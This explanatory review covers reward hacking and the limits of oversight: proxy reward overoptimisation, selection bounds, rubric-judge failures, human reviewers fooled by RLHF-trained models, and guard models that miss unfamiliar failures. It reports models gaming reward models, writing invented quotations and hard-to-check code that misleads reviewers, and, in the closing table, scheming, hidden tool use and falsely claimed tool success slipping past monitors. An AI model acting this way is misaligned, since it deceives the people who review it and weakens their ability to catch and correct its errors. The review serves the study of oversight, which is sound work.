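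*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

```
score = true quality + bias + noise
```

Bias here means a learned reward's systematic preference for some kind of answer, such as long ones. Unlike noise, a bias favours the same kind of answer every time, so training can keep reinforcing that kind of answer. Reward hacking is then a rise in the score caused by the bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

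### FAR.AI's argument and a reply

FAR.AI's 2023 essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, rates oversight schemes by whether the main system could exploit its helper models and whether it has an incentive to. RLHF rates high on incentive because fooling the reward model directly raises the reward that training maximises. Imitation learning rates low because the model only has to copy demonstrations. A tool used only for auditing falls in between. It supplies no training signal, but developers create some pressure to fool it if they abandon training runs that fail the audit.

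The ratings are subjective, but they imply fairly directly that developers need either reviewers that resist attack or schemes that still work when the reviewer is flawed. FAR.AI was more hopeful about the second option. It gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the economy and a 35% chance that they never would.

A commenter on the essay disagreed about the consequences of poor robustness, arguing that it means developers have to buy more human labels. In the commenter's view, the reward model has to be right only about the answers the policy currently gives, and developers can keep asking people about those. If the policy starts exploiting a mistake in the reward model, people mark down the resulting answers, and the next reward model learns from the correction. The commenter also mentioned direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains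 the policy directly on people's comparisons of answers and has no separate reward model to exploit.

A FAR.AI researcher answered that the number of labels needed might grow exponentially if people had to correct most of the errors one by one. Models had remained vulnerable even after deliberate adversarial training, so he saw no reason why the adversarial training that happens by accident in RLHF should work better. But he accepted that fresh human feedback makes RLHF fail less severely than training on a fixed dataset.

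The reply depends on people recognising bad answers. The commenter acknowledged this and treated human error as a separate problem. The assumption is safe for gibberish, but if people approve a plausible-looking failure, more labels will train the next reward model to score it highly too.

### Gold and proxy rewards

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90% of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

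They optimised in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

To measure how far the policy had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. For each answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the answers the new policy gives. The unit is the nat, and a policy that gives only answers whose probability has doubled is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, from the original. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward R:

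```
best of n:                R(d) = d (α − β d)
reinforcement learning:   R(d) = d (α − β ln d)
```

The values of α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise at first, because the proxy is a fairly good guide to quality near the original model, but later they fall while the proxy score keeps rising.

Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/2β for best-of-n, where the gain is α²/4β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, quality would peak at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At twice that distance, the whole gain would be gone. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

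Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so true quality peaked later and higher. The larger policy, five times the size of the smaller one, peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is some evidence that a more capable model does not automatically exploit its reviewer faster, although the team compared only two policy sizes.

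These experiments measure how badly a proxy copies the gold model. They cannot detect the gold model's mistakes, because its score counts as the truth. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation, noting that in real RLHF, labellers may choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. A plausible-looking failure that fools the labeller would count as an improvement in these curves.

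### Do more labels fix it?

Later experiments are relevant to both sides of the argument about FAR.AI's essay. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the repeated process that the commenter had in mind. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrained the reward model and optimised against it again. They, too, used a gold model in place of people.

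Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, as the commenter would expect. Keeping all the old comparisons and adding the new ones worked best. But for most methods the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method tried. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was reliable but somewhat restrictive. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so the exact number of rounds may not be the same for large models.

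Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The curve fitted well, with about half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality.

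How many labels would be enough? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the average gain in true quality from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats:

```
gain  ≤  σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )
```

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, moving further from the original model cannot raise the limit and only gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies increasing K by at most about 0.69 nats.

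The formula can also be solved for the fewest comparisons that could support a given gain. In the most favourable case, p = 1, the minimum is 45 comparisons for a gain of three standard deviations, about 1,500 for four, and about 134,000 for five. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable quality grew about this slowly. For the smallest proxy, the data could not distinguish growth with √(log M) from growth with log M, but they clearly ruled out growth with √M.

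The theorem appears to support FAR.AI's worry about exponential cost, but only under two assumptions. The first is that the quality of each answer is independent of every other, so comparing two answers gives no information about the rest. The second is that developers choose the pairs in advance, whereas the commenter's case was about choosing them during training, which Aouad and colleagues leave for future work.

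### How far selection can reach

None of these curves describe what the bad outputs look like. For best-of-n sampling, a short calculation gives part of the answer. The winning answer can be of a certain type only if at least one of the n candidates is. If the original model produces that type with probability p, then

```
P(winner is of that type)  ≤  1 − (1 − p)ⁿ  ≤  np
```

Selection can therefore make any type of output at most n times as common, however wrong the reward model is. With n = 16, a flaw that scores very highly and appears in 1% of the original model's answers can appear in up to 14.9% of the selected answers. A kind of gibberish that scores even higher, but that the original model writes only once in a billion answers, can rise to at most 16 in a billion, which is still negligible.

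*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability of each answer, which implies the same limit. Let F be the chance that a random answer scores no higher than a given answer, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie, best-of-n gives that answer with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. The answer's original probability is F − F⁻. Because F and F⁻ are between 0 and 1, raising them to the nth power can multiply this difference by at most n.

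No answer's probability rises more than n-fold, so the KL divergence cannot exceed ln n. It is in fact lower, because most winners are not at the very top of the scale, where the n-fold increase applies. Averaging over the winners gives

```
KL  ≤  ln n − (n − 1)/n
```

Beirami and colleagues proved that the right-hand side, which many papers had used as the exact value, is only an upper bound and can be very loose. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.

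| n | Highest possible rate of a 1% flaw | Highest possible rate of one-in-a-billion gibberish | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 4 in a billion | 0.64 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 16 in a billion | 1.84 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1 in 10 million | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1 in a million | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | about 100% | 6 in 100,000 | 10.00 |

Even at n = 60,000, the largest search Gao and colleagues ran, this gibberish would almost never be selected, while nearly every selected answer could contain the 1% flaw.

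### The same limit under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning has no fixed number of candidates, so developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The policy then maximises its average reward r minus λ times the KL divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy has a known form:

```
new probability of y  =  old probability of y × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z
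```

Z is the average of e^(r/λ) over the original model's answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, then Z is at least 1 and e^(r/λ) is at most e^(R/λ), so no answer can become more than e^(R/λ) times as likely as it was under the original model. When R/λ is about 2.8, this limit is 16-fold, the same as for best-of-16.

The limit weakens quickly as the penalty shrinks. At R/λ = 20 it is a factor of nearly 500 million, so a one-in-a-billion output could in principle become about a third of what the model writes. Wolf and colleagues used λ = 0.0001, which would allow a factor of e^10,000 even with a reward range of 1, so in practice there is no limit. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most runs because, in their tests, the penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. In runs like these, the outputs stay natural only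 if training ends before the policy has moved far from the original model.

A limit on the KL divergence alone also doesn't prevent a policy from making a single output much more likely, because the divergence is an average over outputs. Best-of-16 has a divergence of at most 1.84 nats. Another policy with a divergence of 1.84 nats could write the one-in-a-billion gibberish about 10% of the time, instead of 16 times in a billion. Best-of-n rules this out because it limits how much the probability of each answer can rise. A KL penalty gives a similar assurance only when the reward is bounded and the penalty is fairly strong.

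The limits are also relative to the starting model. If developers run best-of-16, train the model to imitate the winners and repeat from the new model, the factors multiply. Eight rounds allow an increase by a factor of 16⁸, or about 4 billion. This is a reason to keep measuring against the original model. FAR.AI's essay similarly suggested returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint from time to time and retraining it under the latest reviewer. The reviewer then only has to resist exploits that have already worked once.

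### Why the errors that remain look right

Staying close to the original model keeps outputs natural, but it does not make them correct. Selecting for approval removes the errors the reviewer can see. Suppose a developer takes the best of 16 answers from a model whose answers are 60% good, 39% visibly wrong, and 1% flawed in a way the reviewer cannot see.

| | Original model | Best of 16, if the hidden flaw scores the same as good work | Best of 16, if the hidden flaw scores higher |
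|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 98.4% | 85.1% |
| Visibly wrong | 39% | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |
| Hidden flaw | 1% | 1.6% | 14.9% |

A visibly wrong answer is selected only when all 16 candidates are visibly wrong, so these errors almost disappear. In both cases the developer ends up with far fewer failures. But the share of failures that are hidden rises from one in 40 to nearly all, so a person who used to catch most of the model's mistakes by reading its answers would now catch almost none.

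In this example, the number of hidden failures depends on how the reviewer scores them. If the reviewer cannot tell the flaw from good work, the flaw's rate settles at 1.6% and stronger selection does not raise it further. If the reviewer prefers the flaw, perhaps because a confident false statement reads better than an honest doubt, the rate climbs towards 100% as n grows. In both cases, more optimisation pressure makes hidden failures a larger share of all failures.

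Agreement with the user's opinions is probably a real example. Models do it fairly often without special training, and people may like it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that several studies found more of this agreement after RLHF, although the evidence was mostly observational and did not isolate the cause.

### Natural failures in rubric training

Training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each question, provides more direct evidence. A model called the verifier checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the verifier's newly credited criteria were rejected by all three models on a stronger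 panel.

With a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, the share of wrong credits grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With a stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

The team then sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer did not state. The remaining 29% were loose matches, such as an answer on the right topic that never made the required claim. These are ordinary shortcomings, and a person would have to check the answer against each criterion to find them. The proportions of the three causes hardly varied during training or between verifiers.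 Training produced more of the same mistakes, as one would expect if it was amplifying flaws the model already had.

A stronger verifier did not solve every problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. After the model was trained on medical questions with the strong verifier, the panel preferred it to the original model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had dropped by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. A reader would notice the added length, but the extra false claims are harder to spot among so many true ones.

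The panel also consisted of models, so it may share blind spots with the verifiers. However, Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against medical and science experts, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

### When optimisation produces strange text

Training against a reviewer can produce mistakes that look unnatural. The summarising model that Wen and colleagues cite earned a high automatic score with barely readable text. A crude metric like this makes strange failures more likely because it gives top scores to unreadable text. If the penalty for diverging from the original model is also weak, nothing else discourages the policy from producing such text.

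Rubrics can fail this way too. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, with a stronger model as the gold judge. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell by more than 20 points from its peak. By then the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science answer hit the length limit.

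Yang and colleagues attribute this to criteria that stayed the same at every step, many of them generic, such as "well-organized". A template that satisfies such a criterion earns its reward on every question, and small increases add up over hundreds of steps. An extreme reward cannot explain the result, since a rubric score never exceeds 1. When the team left out a random half of the criteria at each step, the average late gold score on science rose from 50.4% to 57.4%, but quality still fell by 16 points from its peak.

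This seems to conflict with Mahmoud and colleagues' catalogue of subtle errors, which came from similar questions and the same weak judge. But the catalogue classifies the judge's mistakes on individual criteria and doesn't record whether the whole answer looked odd. An answer made of headers can also get credit for a claim it never states.

A search can find strange errors in reward models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained a policy to write responses that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low, which steered the policy towards text unlike anything in the training data. The paper found such responses and used them to retrain the reward model. Because the search was designed to leave the normal range of outputs, it does not show how often ordinary training would do so.

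### Heavy tails

The remaining exception is mathematical. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the reward as true quality plus an error and examine how often that error is extreme. Extreme values are far rarer in a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, than in a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of financial losses, where crashes are rare but still occur.

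If the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Rewards above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion answers. A policy that raises this to once in a thousand increases the average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats. The other 999 answers in every thousand are the same as before, so true quality barely changes. The high-reward answers are now a billion times as common, and they need not look natural.

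If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty keeps improving true quality. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, however, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this was because errors and quality are not independent in practice. Features that earn an answer an undeserved high score may also make it worse.

They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts with two open reward models to look for heavy tails, and found mostly light ones. They also searched for token strings that the larger reward model would score highly. The best string was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by 0.026. Choosing the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers would add the same divergence. A KL penalty would therefore strongly discourage strange text with that reward model, though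 a better search might have found a high-scoring string that added less divergence.

Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward. This can be harmful, since a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses. A cap also doesn't fix a flaw that already appears in 1% of answers and scores a little too well. Human feedback corrects gibberish much better than it corrects that flaw, because anyone who reads the gibberish will mark it down.

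## People checking answers from models trained on human feedback

Gao and colleagues' experiments had no human labellers, so they could not show what happens when people's feedback is mistaken. Wen and colleagues tested this directly by training language models with RLHF, then paying people to judge outputs from before and after the training, on tasks with known answers.

### Three minutes to read, ten to check a program

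The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. For each question, the model chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had already determined the right answer. In the programming task, the model solved algorithm problems in Python, and its programs again counted as correct if they passed the full unit tests.

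Both models had 7 billion parameters. The team trained the reading model in two separate runs. One used a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. The other used a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models.

Wen and colleagues limited the programming reward to the two simplest tests because programmers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with the programmers' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between one programmer's verdicts and another's (0.63). The correlation was lower for the full tests (0.49).

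Thirty-five experienced readers of English reviewed answers to questions, with three minutes for each question. Ten students with Python experience reviewed programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own test inputs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The team had dropped recruits who did badly in practice rounds, for instance by agreeing with every argument, so the remaining reviewers were probably more careful than typical paid raters. They did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

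### More approval, but hardly more correct answers

After RLHF, people approved more of the outputs, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. Each arrow in the table shows the change from before RLHF to after.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Mistaken verdicts | False acceptance rate | Wrong outputs approved, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 21 → 33 |
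| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 23 → 35 |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 15 → 24 |

Mistaken verdicts include wrong outputs that people approved and correct outputs that they rejected. The false acceptance rate covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF (about 100 in each row), so harder questions cannot explain the increase.

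The last column applies these rates to 100 outputs, 50 of them wrong. If the reviewer also approves 40 of the 50 correct outputs both before and after RLHF, the share of approved outputs that are wrong rises from about 34% to 45% with the task-specific reward.

A reader who tossed a coin would accept half of the wrong answers. People accepted slightly less than half of the model's wrong answers before RLHF and clearly more than half afterwards. They had three minutes with a 4,000-word passage that most adults would need about 15 minutes to read, so they could only skim it and had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

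Reviewers made more mistakes after RLHF even though they tried at least as hard. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% of readers with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one, and nine of the ten programmers, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. The programming result is the least certain statistically (p = 0.049), partly because there were so few programmers.

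### Invented statistics and tangled code

Before RLHF, arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. Some cited nonsensical or irrelevant evidence, and one began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and their evidence was more convincing. In an argument about open-access journals, the model supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic figures, and the reviewer mentioned those figures as a reason for agreeing. Other arguments quoted real passages selectively, so a reviewer could confirm every quotation and still reach the wrong conclusion.

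After RLHF, the wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated loops and conditions, so reviewers struggled to follow them and relied on running tests. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

In one case, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the full tests and the trained model's program passed only 32.6%. The reviewer found the error in the original program by reading it, because its structure was clear. The reviewer couldn't follow the trained model's program, so they wrote three tests, and it passed them all. They mistakenly accepted this worse program because it was harder to check, even though it looked less like good code.

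### Training on the true answer, and a failed detector

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward, which was given only for correct answers and programs. People then reviewed outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused most of the original increase.

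The control also shows how much readers relied on the arguments. The true reward checked only the chosen answer, so training did nothing to improve the argument. Many readers found the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure. Approval rose little or even fell, although more of the answers were right after training.

The team also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, could detect the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues had earlier used a probe on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Given one flawed and one sound program, their probe ranked the flawed one as more suspicious 99.3% of the time. When the team used a similar probe on the RLHF models, it did little better than guessing.

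This may be because the trigger puts the sabotaged model into a distinct internal state, while an RLHF model doesn't have to contain any internal sign that an output is wrong. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector that catches planted flaws will also catch those that arise during ordinary training.

### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training setup may explain much of the result. During training, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage.

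A model without access to the relevant text is unlikely to learn to answer correctly, and a reward model without it can reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the resulting models chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

They then gave both the model and the general reward model the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the newer model and prompts but removed most of the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline must also have depended on the older model or its prompts.

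Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real reviewers do not have time to check long articles either. They also noted that popular training software often shortens inputs. The first reason applies to hurried reviewers, but it does not explain why the model writing the answers should also lack the text. The paper had described its training as standard and mentioned neither restriction.

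The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes a reading model more misleading. It does not change Wen and colleagues' finding that people approved 65% to 70% of the model's wrong answers after RLHF, even though they had the whole passage. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so we don't know how persuasive the repaired model's remaining errors would be.

Even if those errors were as persuasive as the original ones, the repair would still help. Before training, about 51 of every 100 answers were wrong, and people would approve about 24 of them at a false acceptance rate of 46.7%. After training, 28 would be wrong, and people would approve about 20 of them at a rate of 70.2%. People would approve more wrong answers than before training only if the false acceptance rate exceeded 85%.

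The programming experiment had milder versions of the same fault. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain this model. Wen and colleagues also designed the reward to imitate weak checks, so it is unsurprising that the trained model's programs passed such checks. The result is most relevant to developers whose tests are no better than those a hurried programmer would write, since training with thorough tests is closer to the true-reward control.

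### Does more time help?

The deadlines were short, so people may have needed more time. Shaw and Nave (2026) varied the time available in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants could consult an AI assistant while solving puzzles that tend to prompt an intuitive but wrong answer. On randomly chosen puzzles, the assistant confidently gave that wrong answer.

In the first experiment, participants who consulted the assistant followed its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the assistant's influence, because some of them would have made the same intuitive mistake alone. People without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while people with access to it got 31.5% right when its advice was wrong and 71.0% when its advice was right. Both figures for people with access include puzzles on which they chose not to consult it.

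In the next experiment, participants with 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those with no limit. The difference was not statistically reliable. People with more time do not necessarily use it to check, and the participants with no limit could still copy the assistant's answer at once. By contrast, the untimed readers whose verdicts set the correct answers for Wen and colleagues' reading task were given no AI argument, so they had to work from the passage.

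Giving people a reason to check helped more. When Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right, participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% without payment or feedback. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another experiment, in which payment raised the accuracy of people with AI advice only from 9% to 16%, while people without AI reached 27%. Feedback may therefore explain much of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's experiment, although the two studies used different questions and assistants. In real oversight, immediate feedback is often impossible because nobody yet knows the right answer.

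### Expert reviewers

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested people with relevant expertise and a longer deadline. In this trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or more than 12 minutes per case. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

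Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases would be about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the flawed recommendations were worse than having none.

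More experience reduces the effect but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

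| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so those cases were a poor guide to how differently they would handle errors. An audit of a human reviewer therefore needs to include outputs known to be wrong, as well as work the system usually gets right.

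Warnings about specific cases can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with 72 doctors, in which researchers again planted errors in three of six recommendations. One group saw the AI's benchmark accuracy and a colour-coded reliability rating for each recommendation, based on scores from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit would probably shrink if the rating models missed the same errors as the doctors.

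### Confidence, fluency and length

An NEJM Clinician summary of the first doctors' trial calls the problem a "fluency trap". Fluent writing is a plausible cause, but the trial did not compare fluent recommendations with awkward ones. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study followed many wrong suggestions that were just a category on a standard scale, with no written argument. Apparently, believing that a suggestion came from a capable system can be enough to make people follow it.

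In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested the effect of explanations more directly. They showed high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged four correct and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The participants were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw different explanations.

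| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but the table supports this only weakly. Traces raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so they seem to have helped people somewhat. Two-sided explanations had the lowest false acceptance rate, 7 points lower than showing nothing, but each rate for wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgements, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

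Participants' verdicts were more strongly related to their impressions of the reasoning traces. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. Their judgments were correct less often when they found the trace helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). A convincing trace may have made them less careful, or they may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

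Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they knew the solution judged 80.0% of the answers correctly. Those who could not solve the problem judged 46.7% correctly, which is no better than guessing. This fits a finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

None of these experiments varied fluency, length or tone while keeping the content fixed, so they cannot separate the effects of these features. Wen and colleagues' control is the best evidence that persuasive arguments matter in the reading task, since reviewers approved little more often when answers were more often correct but argued unconvincingly. In programming, the incorrect programs that reviewers approved had tangled code but passed the reviewers' tests, so a rule to distrust polished writing would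 not have caught them.

### Clumsy errors also got through

Wen and colleagues' results allow a rare comparison of clumsy and convincing errors on the same questions. Readers approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65% to 70% afterwards. Even if faulty training code helped produce the convincing errors, this supports the claim that people are more likely to miss errors that look plausible. But the models were small and old by current standards. Stronger models would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, and none of these studies measured whether the remaining mistakes would be harder to spot.

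Hurried reviewers also accepted many errors even before RLHF could have made them more convincing. In all three rows of Wen and colleagues' table, the false acceptance rate before RLHF was about two-thirds of the rate afterwards. Better training rewards would therefore solve only part of the problem, because reviewers also need a practical way to check the answer.

The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that natural-looking errors are the main threat to human review. None of the studies showed people strings of junk characters or other off-manifold outputs. Participants would presumably have rejected most of these, just as people can usually still recognize an image despite pixel noise that makes an ordinary classifier mislabel it. The experiments that planted errors also fixed their frequency, so they cannot show how common such errors are in ordinary AI output.

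If plausible errors are common, reviewers who escalate only the cases they feel unsure about will miss many of them. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about as confident when the assistant's advice was wrong as when it was right. Their confidence was still somewhat informative, because more confident answers were more often correct. But in the first experiment, access to the assistant raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

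## Language models as reviewers

People are slow and expensive reviewers, so developers often use a language model instead. A model can read a 4,000-word passage in seconds, which removes the time pressure that Wen and colleagues' readers faced. But it may approve text that no person would take seriously, and, like a person, it can miss errors in fluent work.

### Judges, reward models and guard models

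A model judge receives a task, an output and usually some grading criteria, and writes a verdict. A reward model returns a number instead. Developers commonly train one on pairs of answers to the same prompt x, adjusting its weights to minimise

```
−log σ( r(x, better answer) − r(x, worse answer) )
```

Here r is the score, and σ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability. The loss is small when the better answer scores much higher.

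A guard model, or safety classifier, reads a conversation and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. The developer sets a threshold above which the system blocks the conversation or sends it to a person for review. A lower threshold catches more unsafe conversations but also flags more safe ones.

All of these reviewers learn from a limited sample of text, and training doesn't determine how they score text unlike that sample. They can also misjudge text that looks familiar. A model that doesn't run a program or trace it line by line has to rely on features that usually accompany correct programs, and a plausible-looking but incorrect program has those features too.

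### Failures a guard model has not seen

Commercial guard models are trained on so many kinds of harm that it is hard to find one absent from their training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guards on about 85,000 conversations, deliberately leaving out seven kinds of failure. They set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, then measured how many failures it caught. The table shows the results for a 9-billion-parameter guard.

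| Failure | What happens in the conversation | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | The same kinds of harm as in training | 90.8% |
| Controlling | The assistant tries to direct the user's life | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant praises or reinforces whatever the user believes | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | An unusual prompt gets the assistant to help with a harmful request | 46.3% |
| Scheming | The assistant notices a test and hides a harmful long-term plan | 37.1% |
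| Hidden tool use | The assistant secretly takes an action, such as sending out private data | 2.8% |
| Missing tools | The assistant pretends that a failed or impossible action succeeded | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | The assistant writes code with security holes | 0.0% |

The paper's headline average of 38.8% includes the familiar harm. Across the seven unfamiliar failures alone, the average is 31.3%.

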